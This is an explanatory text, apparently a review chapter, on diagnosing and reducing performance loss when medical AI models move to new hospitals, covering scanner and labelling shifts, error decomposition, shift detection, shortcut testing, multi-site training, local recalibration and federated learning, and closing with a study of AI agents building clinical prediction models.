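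A smaller study of this kind, *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, compared four scanners using 14 people. Before correction, measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed between scanners in the same people.

Double labelling requires no travel. The multiple sclerosis trials showed how much labels alone can matter. The experts should follow their usual rules without seeing each other's labels, and the sample should include many borderline cases, where the rules are most likely to conflict.

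Two causes can also make each other worse. Suppose researchers scan the same patients on both hospitals' scanners and have both teams label them. The table shows how often A's model agrees with the label:

| | A's labels | B's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's scanner | 90% | 82% |
| B's scanner | 84% | 70% |

The total loss is 20 points. If the scanner changes first, it accounts for 6 points and the labels for 14. If the labels change first, they account for 8 and the scanner for 12. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each factor's share over the two orders, which attributes 9 points to the scanner and 11 to the labels.

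Gordaliza and colleagues used this method to divide the loss on their multiple sclerosis scans. Nobody had rescanned the patients, so the researchers estimated the mixed cells with importance weights. Their approach requires knowing in advance what causes what. In a simulation in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), only the relation between input and outcome had changed, but the same kind of calculation attributed the loss to two mechanisms when it used the wrong causal diagram.

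### Splitting a rise in errors

Often a hospital can't rescan or relabel anything and has only the model's errors on its own patients. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to divide a rise in errors into a part due to patient mix and a remainder. Suppose A's model makes these errors, with dialysis patients counted separately from the two age groups:

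| | Under 60 | 60 and over | On dialysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients at A | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of patients at B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Error at A | 6% | 18% | Unknown |
| Error at B | 9% | 24% | 40% |

The average error is 8.4% at A and 21.2% at B, a rise of 12.8 points. A fair comparison needs a mix of patients whom both hospitals see. If p is a group's share at A and q its share at B, Cai and colleagues give the group a weight proportional to

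p × q / (p + q)

This is 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for the younger group, 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133 for the older group and zero for dialysis patients. The shared mix is therefore two thirds younger and one third older patients. The rise in errors then has three parts:

| Patient mix | Errors | Average error | Increase | Meaning of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's | A's | 8.4% | | |
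| Shared | A's | 10.0% | 1.6 | More of the harder patients A also sees |
| Shared | B's | 14.0% | 4.0 | More errors on the same kinds of patients |
| B's | B's | 21.2% | 7.2 | More patients who are rare or absent at A |

Patient mix accounts for 8.8 of the 12.8 points, leaving 4.0. Reweighting A's data may help with 1.6 of the 8.8 points, but addressing the other 7.2 requires data from dialysis patients. The split is approximate because B's scanner may have caused some of the errors on dialysis patients. Nobody can check this because A has no dialysis patients.

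Real patients differ in more than one characteristic, so developers train a classifier to estimate which hospital each patient came from. If both hospitals supply equal numbers of patients, each patient from A is weighted by the estimated probability of coming from B, and each patient from B by the estimated probability of coming from A. Patients who could have come from either hospital then represent the shared mix.

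Cai and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the cause of the failure. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately left out education, which differs between that state and Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the remainder, and a new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

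The remainder can therefore include population differences that the model's inputs don't capture. At a hospital, for example, unrecorded differences in how severe patients' illnesses are could be mistaken for a fault in the scanner or the labels.

Small samples are another problem. If B has labelled only 200 patients, the 95% interval for its average error extends about 6 points either way, which is more than the 4-point remainder. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that many methods of this kind give no confidence intervals, though Cai and colleagues' method does.

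### Comparing patients with the training data

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder to measure how closely each new patient resembles the training patients. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The reconstruction is less accurate for patients unlike those in the training data, so its error measures dissimilarity. A hospital can share the trained autoencoder without sharing patient records.

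Researchers predicted death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure for 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals, training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth. They measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Unlike the AUC, the Brier score can be averaged over subgroups.

The model did worse at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in internal testing. Reweighting the new patients to resemble the training patients shrank or eliminated the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that patient mix caused most of it there. At Hospital 4, errors rose sharply only among the tenth of patients least like the training patients. A hospital could use the model for the others and flag that tenth for a doctor.

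The gap remained at Hospital 5, where reweighting raised the death rate only from 2.7% to 2.8%, compared with 3.4% in the training hospitals. Patients with similar recorded characteristics therefore seem to have had different outcomes there, perhaps because of differences in care or in characteristics that weren't recorded. But Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths among 1,672 patients, so chance may explain part of the difference.

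In all five tests, errors were markedly higher for dissimilar patients. The Brier score exaggerates this difference if dissimilar patients also die more often. Predicting the correct average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.029 when 3% die and 0.09 when 10% die, although the predictions are equally uninformative. The AUC, which doesn't have this problem, also differed between the groups.

### Identifying a shift without labels

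A hospital that has just installed a model may have no labels. The algorithm by Roschewitz and colleagues needs only unlabelled images from the new site, a reference set of up to 2,000 images typical of those used to validate the model, the model's outputs for both sets, and embeddings from another network. That network should be self-supervised, meaning it learned from unlabelled images. One trained on everyday photographs worked well.

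1. Compare the model's predicted probabilities in the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
2. Compare the embeddings by measuring the distance between the two sets. Then shuffle the images between the sets many times to see how large a distance chance would produce.
3. If either test finds a difference, after allowing for the number of tests, estimate the new disease rate from the model's outputs.
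4. Resample the reference set to that disease rate and repeat the comparisons.

The conclusion depends on what the resampling removes:

| Embeddings after resampling | Outputs after resampling | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No longer differ | Not needed | Prevalence shift |
| Still differ | Differed before, but no longer do | Prevalence and covariate shift |
| Still differ | Any other result | Covariate shift only |

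Comparing outputs and comparing embeddings are both necessary. With 250 mammography exams, outputs alone revealed only 25% of scanner changes, while most embeddings revealed at least 80%. Outputs worked much better for detecting changes in prevalence.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the algorithm on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with 200 random samples for each setting. It correctly identified prevalence shift in 85% of tests with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. Its accuracy averaged 89% for scanner or source changes with 500 images (250 exams for mammograms) and 85% for mixed shifts with 1,000. They created the shifts by resampling existing collections, so a new hospital that differs in many ways at once may be harder to classify.

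The algorithm can't distinguish a new scanner from a new population, because it classifies both as covariate shift. Metadata such as the scanner model and patients' ages could help separate them. The algorithm also can't detect annotation shift, such as a different cut-off for calling a lung nodule suspicious, because that doesn't change the unlabelled images.

A detected shift also doesn't mean that the model has got worse. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares changes in the input with changes in AUC over 20 batches of images from other sites. It concludes that input shift is a useful early warning but doesn't reliably predict a drop in performance.

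### Editing one feature of an image

If developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can change that part of the image and leave the rest alone. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this for chest X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The user describes the desired result in words and marks one area to edit and, if necessary, another to preserve. The software can slightly adjust the unmarked area to avoid visible edges.

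Researchers removed the signs of Covid-19 from 2,774 X-rays. In 628 others, they removed the pneumothorax but left the chest drain. The right answer for every edited image was therefore "no disease".

| Model | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19, with positive and negative cases from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Covid-19, with both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
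| Pneumothorax, trained on data where drains nearly always mean disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The model with the best Covid-19 result had learned almost nothing useful about Covid-19. It still classified about 94% of the edited images as positive, so it must have relied on other features, such as the markers in the corner. The model trained on a single source did equally well on real and edited images, so flaws in the editing probably did not cause the failure.

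Editing also made the pneumothorax test practical, because the real test set had only 16 images with a drain but no pneumothorax. The better pneumothorax model still lost 12 points, either because it relied somewhat on drains or because some edits were imperfect.

When the researchers used the same software to add pacemakers to X-rays of mostly healthy people, the Dice score of a model that outlines lungs fell from 0.974 to 0.850. The score of a model trained on more varied patients fell less, from 0.955 to 0.873.

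Image editing can identify the cause of a failure only if someone already suspects the right feature and the diffusion model can draw the change convincingly. The diffusion model may also have learned the association being tested, so an edit that removes a pneumothorax may remove the chest drain too unless the drain's area is marked for preservation.

### Do heat maps reveal errors?

Many medical models come with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A doctor might distrust a lung diagnosis if the map highlights the corner of the X-ray. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this kind of check in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

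For each map they calculated

enrichment = share of the highlighting inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means the highlighting is as dense in the chest as elsewhere. They then calculated an AUC for how well enrichment separated correct alarms from false ones, and compared it with the AUC for the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold.

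| Convolutional network | Enrichment | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011 at any site, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. After accounting for confidence, alarms with more highlighting inside the chest were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi, so a rule learned at NIH adjusted the Hanoi predictions in the wrong direction.

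False alarms usually had plausible maps because something in the chest had misled the model. The study used only one numerical summary of each map and didn't test how radiologists would use the maps. Still, it gives hospitals little reason to trust a diagnosis just because its map looks sensible.

The same experiment shows why developers should check thresholds separately. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at the NIH threshold, although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82. In Hanoi, its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain this, since five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

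### Leaving out one site at a time

Developers with data from several hospitals can estimate how much performance a model is likely to lose at a new site before they deploy it there. They train the model on data from all the hospitals but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of estimating a model's performance at new sources, using 103,438 ECGs from five sources. Ordinary cross-validation, which divides patients at random, overestimated performance, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out whole sources for testing gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more.

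They vary because each hospital counts as only one observation, however many patients it has. Suppose the five AUCs are 0.90, 0.86, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.72. Their average is 0.82 and their standard deviation 0.071. If the hospitals are a random sample and their AUCs roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% intervals are:

| | Average over all hospitals | Next single hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hospitals tested | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.60 to 1 |
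| 20 hospitals tested, same average and spread | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.67 to 0.97 |

More patients from the same five hospitals would hardly narrow these intervals. Adding hospitals would make the average much more certain, but it wouldn't remove the real differences between them, so the result at the next one would still be hard to predict.

A low score at one site also doesn't identify the cause. In the ECG study, the hospital in Shandong used different diagnosis codes from the other four sources. Its codes did not indicate whether an abnormal recording had a normal (sinus) rhythm, so the researchers had to predict that label with another model. A poor result for that label in Shandong could therefore come from how the label was assigned rather than from the patients or equipment.

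### What a dataset has to record

These methods work only if the people who collect the data write down what might differ:

| Question | What the dataset needs |
| --- | --- |
| Did the equipment change? | Device, settings and processing for each image |
| Did the labelling change? | Written rules, and each expert's own label |
| Did routines change? | Dates, reasons for tests, and versions of codes and software |
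| Did the patients change? | Age, severity, other illnesses, and how people entered the dataset |
| Is the test set really separate? | Coded patient identifiers and the original source of each image |

*Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends recording MRI details such as repetition time, echo time, flip angle and magnet strength, and checking that the values are consistent and plausible. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, most public chest X-ray collections document neither exposure settings nor processing. Without those records, anyone who suspects that the equipment caused a failure has to guess from the images.

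Information about labelling is often missing too. *VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for imaging datasets, points out that the existing standard for brain scans doesn't cover who made the labels and how. Free-text descriptions can include this, but the archives they come with may have no consistent structure, so software can't easily match a label to the person who made it.

Missing identifiers can undermine the test itself. Leinonen and colleagues couldn't check four of their five sources for repeated recordings of the same patient. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports widespread reuse of images across public medical datasets, detected with perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when someone resizes or compresses an image. Developers can use the approximately 526,000 hashes it published to check whether an "external" test set contains images from their own training data.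 Such overlap would make a model look better at a new site than it is.

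## Training on many sites or adapting to each one

Developers can prepare for differences between hospitals without knowing which difference will cause trouble. They can train on data from many hospitals, restrict the model to relations that hold at all of them, or fit a model to each hospital separately. The choice depends partly on whether they want one model that works anywhere or the best model for a particular hospital.

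### Training on many hospitals

Adding hospitals to the training data helps if it breaks the association between the site signature and the disease. Suppose hospital A uses portable X-ray machines and 30% of its patients have pneumonia, while hospital B uses fixed machines and 2% have it. Each hospital supplies 1,000 images.

| Training hospitals | Pneumonia in portable images | Pneumonia in fixed images |
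| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 30% | 2% |
| Ten like A and ten like B | 30% | 2% |
| A, B and C (portable machines, 2% pneumonia) | 16% | 2% |
| A, B, C and D (fixed machines, 30% pneumonia) | 16% | 16% |

Adding C and D to the training data removes the shortcut, whereas training on twenty hospitals like A and B would leave it in place despite providing ten times the data. A network that recognises each hospital could still learn four separate disease rates, but the type of machine would no longer mislead it at a fifth hospital. The chest X-ray experiments by Zech and colleagues are consistent with this, since their model seemed to do best in Indiana when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals.

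Pooling can also fail because hospitals label the same thing differently. In the multiple sclerosis trials, a network trained on all six labelling styles did slightly worse than separate networks until its input also identified which trial each scan came from.

According to Lasko and colleagues, adding a new hospital's health records to the training set raises a model's performance there to the level of the original hospital, but its performance at a third hospital can still be close to random. Two hospitals are evidently too few for a model to learn how hospitals differ in general.

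Training on many more hospitals may work better. In *Auto-MD-bench*, a benchmark of 15 medical prediction tasks, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained simple tree-based models for two intensive-care tasks. For predicting death, they used a database of 208 American hospitals and tested the model at hospitals left out of training, where it kept 99% of the score it achieved without a change of hospital. For predicting sepsis, they trained the model on one hospital system and tested it on another, where it kept only 52%.

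This contrast is encouraging for multi-site training, but other differences may contribute to it. Death is unambiguous, whereas the label and timing of sepsis depend on what staff do. The model behind the sepsis score without a change of hospital was also trained on more data, drawn from both systems.

### Learning only what holds everywhere

Some researchers want models to ignore whatever varies between hospitals. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, makes the case for relying on physiology. The relation between pressure, flow and resistance in the arteries is the same everywhere, while the number of blood tests that staff order for a deteriorating patient is not. Vallée states the goal as

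P(Y | Z, E) = P(Y | Z)

where Y is the outcome, Z is what the model extracts from the patient's data, and E is the hospital. Once Z is known, knowing the hospital adds nothing to the prediction.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find such a Z from the data. In its practical form, it minimises the sum over all training hospitals of

error + λ × slope²

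The slope is the rate at which a hospital's error would change if someone scaled up the model's outputs slightly. It is zero if rescaling the outputs can't reduce that error. Training therefore penalizes a model whose outputs are too weak for one hospital and too strong for another, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose developers want to predict the severity of patients' illness from either a blood value or the number of tests doctors ordered. They have rescaled all three quantities to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The blood value has a correlation of 0.6 with severity at both training hospitals, A and B. The number of tests has a correlation of 0.9 with severity at A and 0.5 at B.

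| | Number of tests | Blood value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient fitted to both hospitals | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mean squared error at A | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Mean squared error at B | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Total error | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Slope at A and B | −0.28 and 0.28 | 0 and 0 |

Ordinary training would choose the number of tests because it gives a lower total error. With λ = 2, invariant risk minimisation adds 2 × (0.28² + 0.28²) = 0.31 to that total, raising it to 1.33, so it chooses the blood value instead. This choice helps at a hospital where the number of tests is unrelated to severity. There, the model based on tests has an error of 1.49, while predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1. The blood value's error stays at 0.64 if its relation to severity holds there too.

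Group distributionally robust optimisation, a related method, minimises the error at the hospital where the model does worst. It would also choose the blood value here, because 0.64 is lower than 0.79.

Both methods can exclude an unreliable feature only if its correlation with the outcome differs between the training hospitals. If the number of tests had a correlation of 0.9 at B as well, both methods would select that feature, and the model would still fail at the new hospital.

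These methods have done poorly in large comparisons. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of seven image collections for testing models on kinds of images absent from training. When they gave every method the same network and amount of tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

The WILDS benchmark gave similar results. Its tasks include finding tumours in lymph-node tissue from a new hospital after training on three others, and identifying animals at new camera locations. CORAL, another method in the comparison, makes the embeddings from different sites statistically similar.

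| Method | Tissue from a new hospital (accuracy) | New camera locations (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 0.310 |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 0.328 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 64.2% | 0.151 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 68.4% | 0.239 |

With ordinary training, accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals was about 93%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The tissue results varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but none came close to closing the gap. One likely reason is that a large network can fit nearly all its training cases. Its error is then close to zero at every training hospital, leaving little error for these objectives to act on. Importance weighting has the same problem.

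Better encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings, have probably helped more since then. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models consistently performed better on altered and unfamiliar images than older networks did, although they still lost accuracy when the test images were less similar to the training images. Developers can also combine the two approaches by adding an invariance objective to whichever encoder they have, as *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* proposes.

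Lasko and colleagues object to the goal of making a model work at other sites, because removing any information that isn't redundant should make the model less accurate. In the example, a model built for hospital A alone would have an error of 0.19 using the number of tests and 0.64 using the blood value. Choosing the blood value so that the model works elsewhere would give A's patients much worse predictions.

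Vallée concedes that treatments and resources differ between hospitals and affect patients, so a model that ignores them may lose useful information. Vallée suggests starting with signals whose physiology is well understood, such as blood-pressure waveforms, and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that the approach beats simpler corrections.

The objection is strongest for health records, where ordering habits give information about how ill a patient is. It is weaker for microscope slides, because the brand of scanner gives no information about the tumour. Fine-tuning models to ignore stain and scanner differences slightly improved their average performance on other tasks.

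### Fitting the model to each hospital

In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) argue that hospitals should share a procedure for building models instead of a finished model. They regard a prediction model as a record of how one hospital's physicians work, so they think it is a mistake to aim for a model that suits every hospital.

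The same software ran at three German hospitals, where it trained separate networks to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. The hospitals then used the models in routine care in 2021. At discharge, the average AUC was 0.942 at the hospital where a model was trained and 0.863 at the other two. The largest drop was 0.205, for a kidney model trained at a heart and diabetes centre and tested on patients from a hospital in Stuttgart.

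This shows that a model trained at a single hospital performs worse at others, but not that separate models beat a shared one, because the team did not train a model on all three hospitals together. When de Dombal compared these options for abdominal pain, pooled probabilities did nearly as well as a hospital's own. The labels in the German study also came from each hospital's diagnosis codes, so the local models may have done better partly because they had learned local coding habits. The figure of 0.942 uses information from the whole stay. At the end of the first day, when a warning is more useful, the average AUC was 0.831. Several of the authors worked for Dedalus, the company that built the software.

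A hospital that can't train its own model can still recalibrate someone else's by converting the model's scores into probabilities that match local outcomes. Sun and colleagues used isotonic regression, which assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose a model gives four groups of 100 patients risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 2, 6, 5 and 15 patients in those groups have the disease. The third group has a higher score than the second but fewer cases, so isotonic regression merges the two. The new risks are 2%, 5.5%, 5.5% and 15%.

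Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities but doesn't improve how it ranks patients. That requires fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on labelled data from local patients. The amount of data matters. Updating the arthritis model with 125 patients didn't change its AUC. In *Auto-MD-bench*, adding 500 labelled patients from the new hospital raised the simple sepsis model's score from 52% to 65% of what it achieved without a change of hospital, which left most of the gap.

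### Hospitals with too little data

D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, show why many hospitals can't follow the German example. They interviewed staff at 17 hospitals, mostly in Belgium, about intensive care. Five did not store their monitoring data after patients left and worked only with discharge forms, so they had little data for training a model. None of the units had an AI component in its routine systems.

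The researchers also measured how much data a model needs, using more than ten years of records from one very large American hospital. The AUC of a model for acute kidney injury rose from 0.66 to 0.86 as they added data and was still rising when the data ran out at about 42,000 stays. Models that predict whether a patient will return to intensive care stopped improving at about 24,000 stays. A unit with 300 patients a year would need 80 years to collect 24,000 stays.

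Reusing an existing model reduced the need for data only a little. When the team added urine measurements to the kidney model, training from scratch took 21% of the data to reach an AUC of 0.75, while starting from the old model took just under 18%. The team used a very simple method and expected better ones to reduce the need for data further.

Local models also go out of date. When D'Hondt and colleagues trained the kidney model on records from before the hospital changed its software and tested it on later records, its AUC was 0.70 instead of 0.86. Part of that drop may come from the smaller training set, since this model needs a lot of data. But a hospital that trains its own model still has to keep staff who can retrain it.

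Small hospitals therefore have good reason to want models that work outside the sites where they were trained, even if a local model would be better in principle. Lasko and colleagues consider it a practical compromise to train one model on data from several hospitals, with the hospital's name as an input. When another hospital joins, developers continue training the model on its data. Alternatively, each hospital can fine-tune a shared foundation model. Either way, a small hospital needs data from far fewer patients than it would to train a model from scratch, but it still needs some labelled data.

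### Training together without sharing records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. D’Hondt and colleagues suggest federated learning as a way round this, though they did not test it. In the standard version, a central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients and sends back the new weights (the numbers inside the network). The server averages them,

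new weight = Σ (patients at hospital k / all patients) × weight from hospital k

and then sends out the result for another round.

This works well if the hospitals are similar, but differences between them can bias the result. Suppose a model has one weight, and hospitals A and B have equal numbers of patients. The best value is 0 at A and 10 at B. The input varies three times as much between patients at B, so moving away from the best value increases the error nine times as fast there. Training on the pooled records would give

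(1 × 0 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 9

If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5 in every round. The hospitals can avoid this by sending back their weights after each small step, but then they need many more rounds.

Federated learning also doesn't resolve the original disagreement. If A and B label nodules by different rules, their updates train the model toward conflicting predictions, just as their labels would in a pooled dataset. The conflict may be harder to find because nobody sees all the data.

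### Does a larger training set help?

Foundation models offer another way to train on many sites, since developers can use huge numbers of unlabelled images. Studies appear to disagree on whether more images make these models robust. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between training-set size and robustness for the 20 pathology models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, but Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation among 14 models.

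The first study compared images from different hospitals, so its robustness index reflects differences in staining, tissue preparation and scanners together, while Thiringer and colleagues varied only the scanner. More training data might help with differences in staining and preparation but help less with differences between scanners. A correlation of 0.692 also allows many exceptions, which could easily hide the trend among 14 models.

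*HERO*, a technical report by Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), describes an exception. It presents a model from the company Caris Life Sciences and compares it with six others on the same robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Slides in training | Robustness index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.757 |
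| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.861 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 |

Among the first six models, the index rises by roughly 0.23 for every tenfold increase in slides. HERO scores higher than all six with less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2, and its slides all came from one laboratory.

Li and colleagues selected HERO's training images more carefully. In their archive, specimens from the female genital tract made up 7% of the slides but 27% of the small images cut from them, because the tissue sections are large. They grouped the images by appearance and capped the number from each group so that common patterns didn't crowd out rare ones. They also randomly varied the stain colours during training. This is a company's report on its own model, and it doesn't show which of these choices mattered.

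Fine-tuning provides better evidence that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. SPECTRA, the method from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, used tissue from a single institution but raised every model's robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366. The weakest models gained most, and the scores converged at about 0.9. Fine-tuning on the same tissue under many conditions apparently made up for much of the difference in the models' original training data.

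Making the network itself larger also seems to bring diminishing returns. Yajnik and colleagues found that medium-sized models were at least as resilient as the largest ones. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* likewise suggests that performance on medical tasks depends on the number of patients and the variety of tissue, along with network design and data quality.

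### General-purpose models across slides and hospitals

General-purpose models that handle text and images may rely less on a hospital's signature, because their developers did not train them mainly on pathology slides. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, tested this by having each model choose which of two images was more like a reference image, so guessing would be right half the time. One image showed the same type of tissue as the reference but came from a different slide or hospital, and the other showed different tissue from the same slide or hospital.

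The table gives the range of accuracies in the three tests across slides.

| Tissue | Five pathology models | Six general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer (HER2ST) | 44% to 46% | 53% to 57% |
| Colorectal cancer (CCTGS) | 55% to 72% | 64% to 75% |
| Breast cancer (TIGER) | 19% to 23% | 35% to 46% |

Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern between hospitals. The general-purpose models did better than the pathology models but still not well, and on TIGER every model did worse than guessing. The comparison also favoured the general-purpose models, because the researchers instructed them to ignore staining and look at cells and tissue structure. The pathology models had no such instructions, and the researchers measured the distance between their embeddings instead of training a classifier on them.

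The test suggests that a model can compare tissue across slides without special training on pathology. It measured similarity, not diagnosis, so it doesn't show that a hospital should replace its pathology model. The general-purpose models tested included GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger ones are now available.

### When AI agents build the model

Hospitals without data scientists might soon ask AI agents to build or adapt models. Zhou and colleagues tested four such agents in October 2026, all using the language model Qwen3.8 Flash. The agents had 12 hours per task to write code, train models and check the results, without access to the test labels.

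For sepsis, the score rewards timely alarms and penalises false and missed ones. A model that never raises an alarm scores 0, and the best possible score is 1.

| Who built the model | Score at the new hospital | Share of the score without a change of hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers (simple tree-based model) | 0.199 | 52% |
| AIDE | 0.168 | 41% |
| Codex | 0.231 | 52% |
| Autoresearch | 0.268 | 61% |
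| AI Scientist v2 (one valid run) | 0.228 | 63% |

Three of the four agents beat the simple model, but all of their models lost more than a third of their score at new hospitals. Codex's score rose to 0.299 with 500 labelled patients from the new hospital. Predictions of death in intensive care scored almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. The simple models showed the same pattern, so the agents neither caused nor solved the problem with sepsis.

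The agents checked performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments. Such checks would have been useful, because in all four tasks of predicting death in intensive care, every valid model did worst on the oldest third of patients. The gap between the best and worst age groups was similar for the simple models, so the agents' methods didn't create it.

The agents' models were also less well calibrated than the simple models. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.086 for Codex and 0.075 for Autoresearch, compared with 0.027 for the simple models. Codex had a smaller gap with other language models, reaching 0.029 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changing the instructions also helped. When the researchers added calibration to the stated goal of a task about hospital readmission in diabetes, the agents' average gap fell from 0.172 to 0.016 with almost the same AUC. The researchers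 did not test whether asking for equal performance across age groups, or for good results at an unseen hospital, would work as well.
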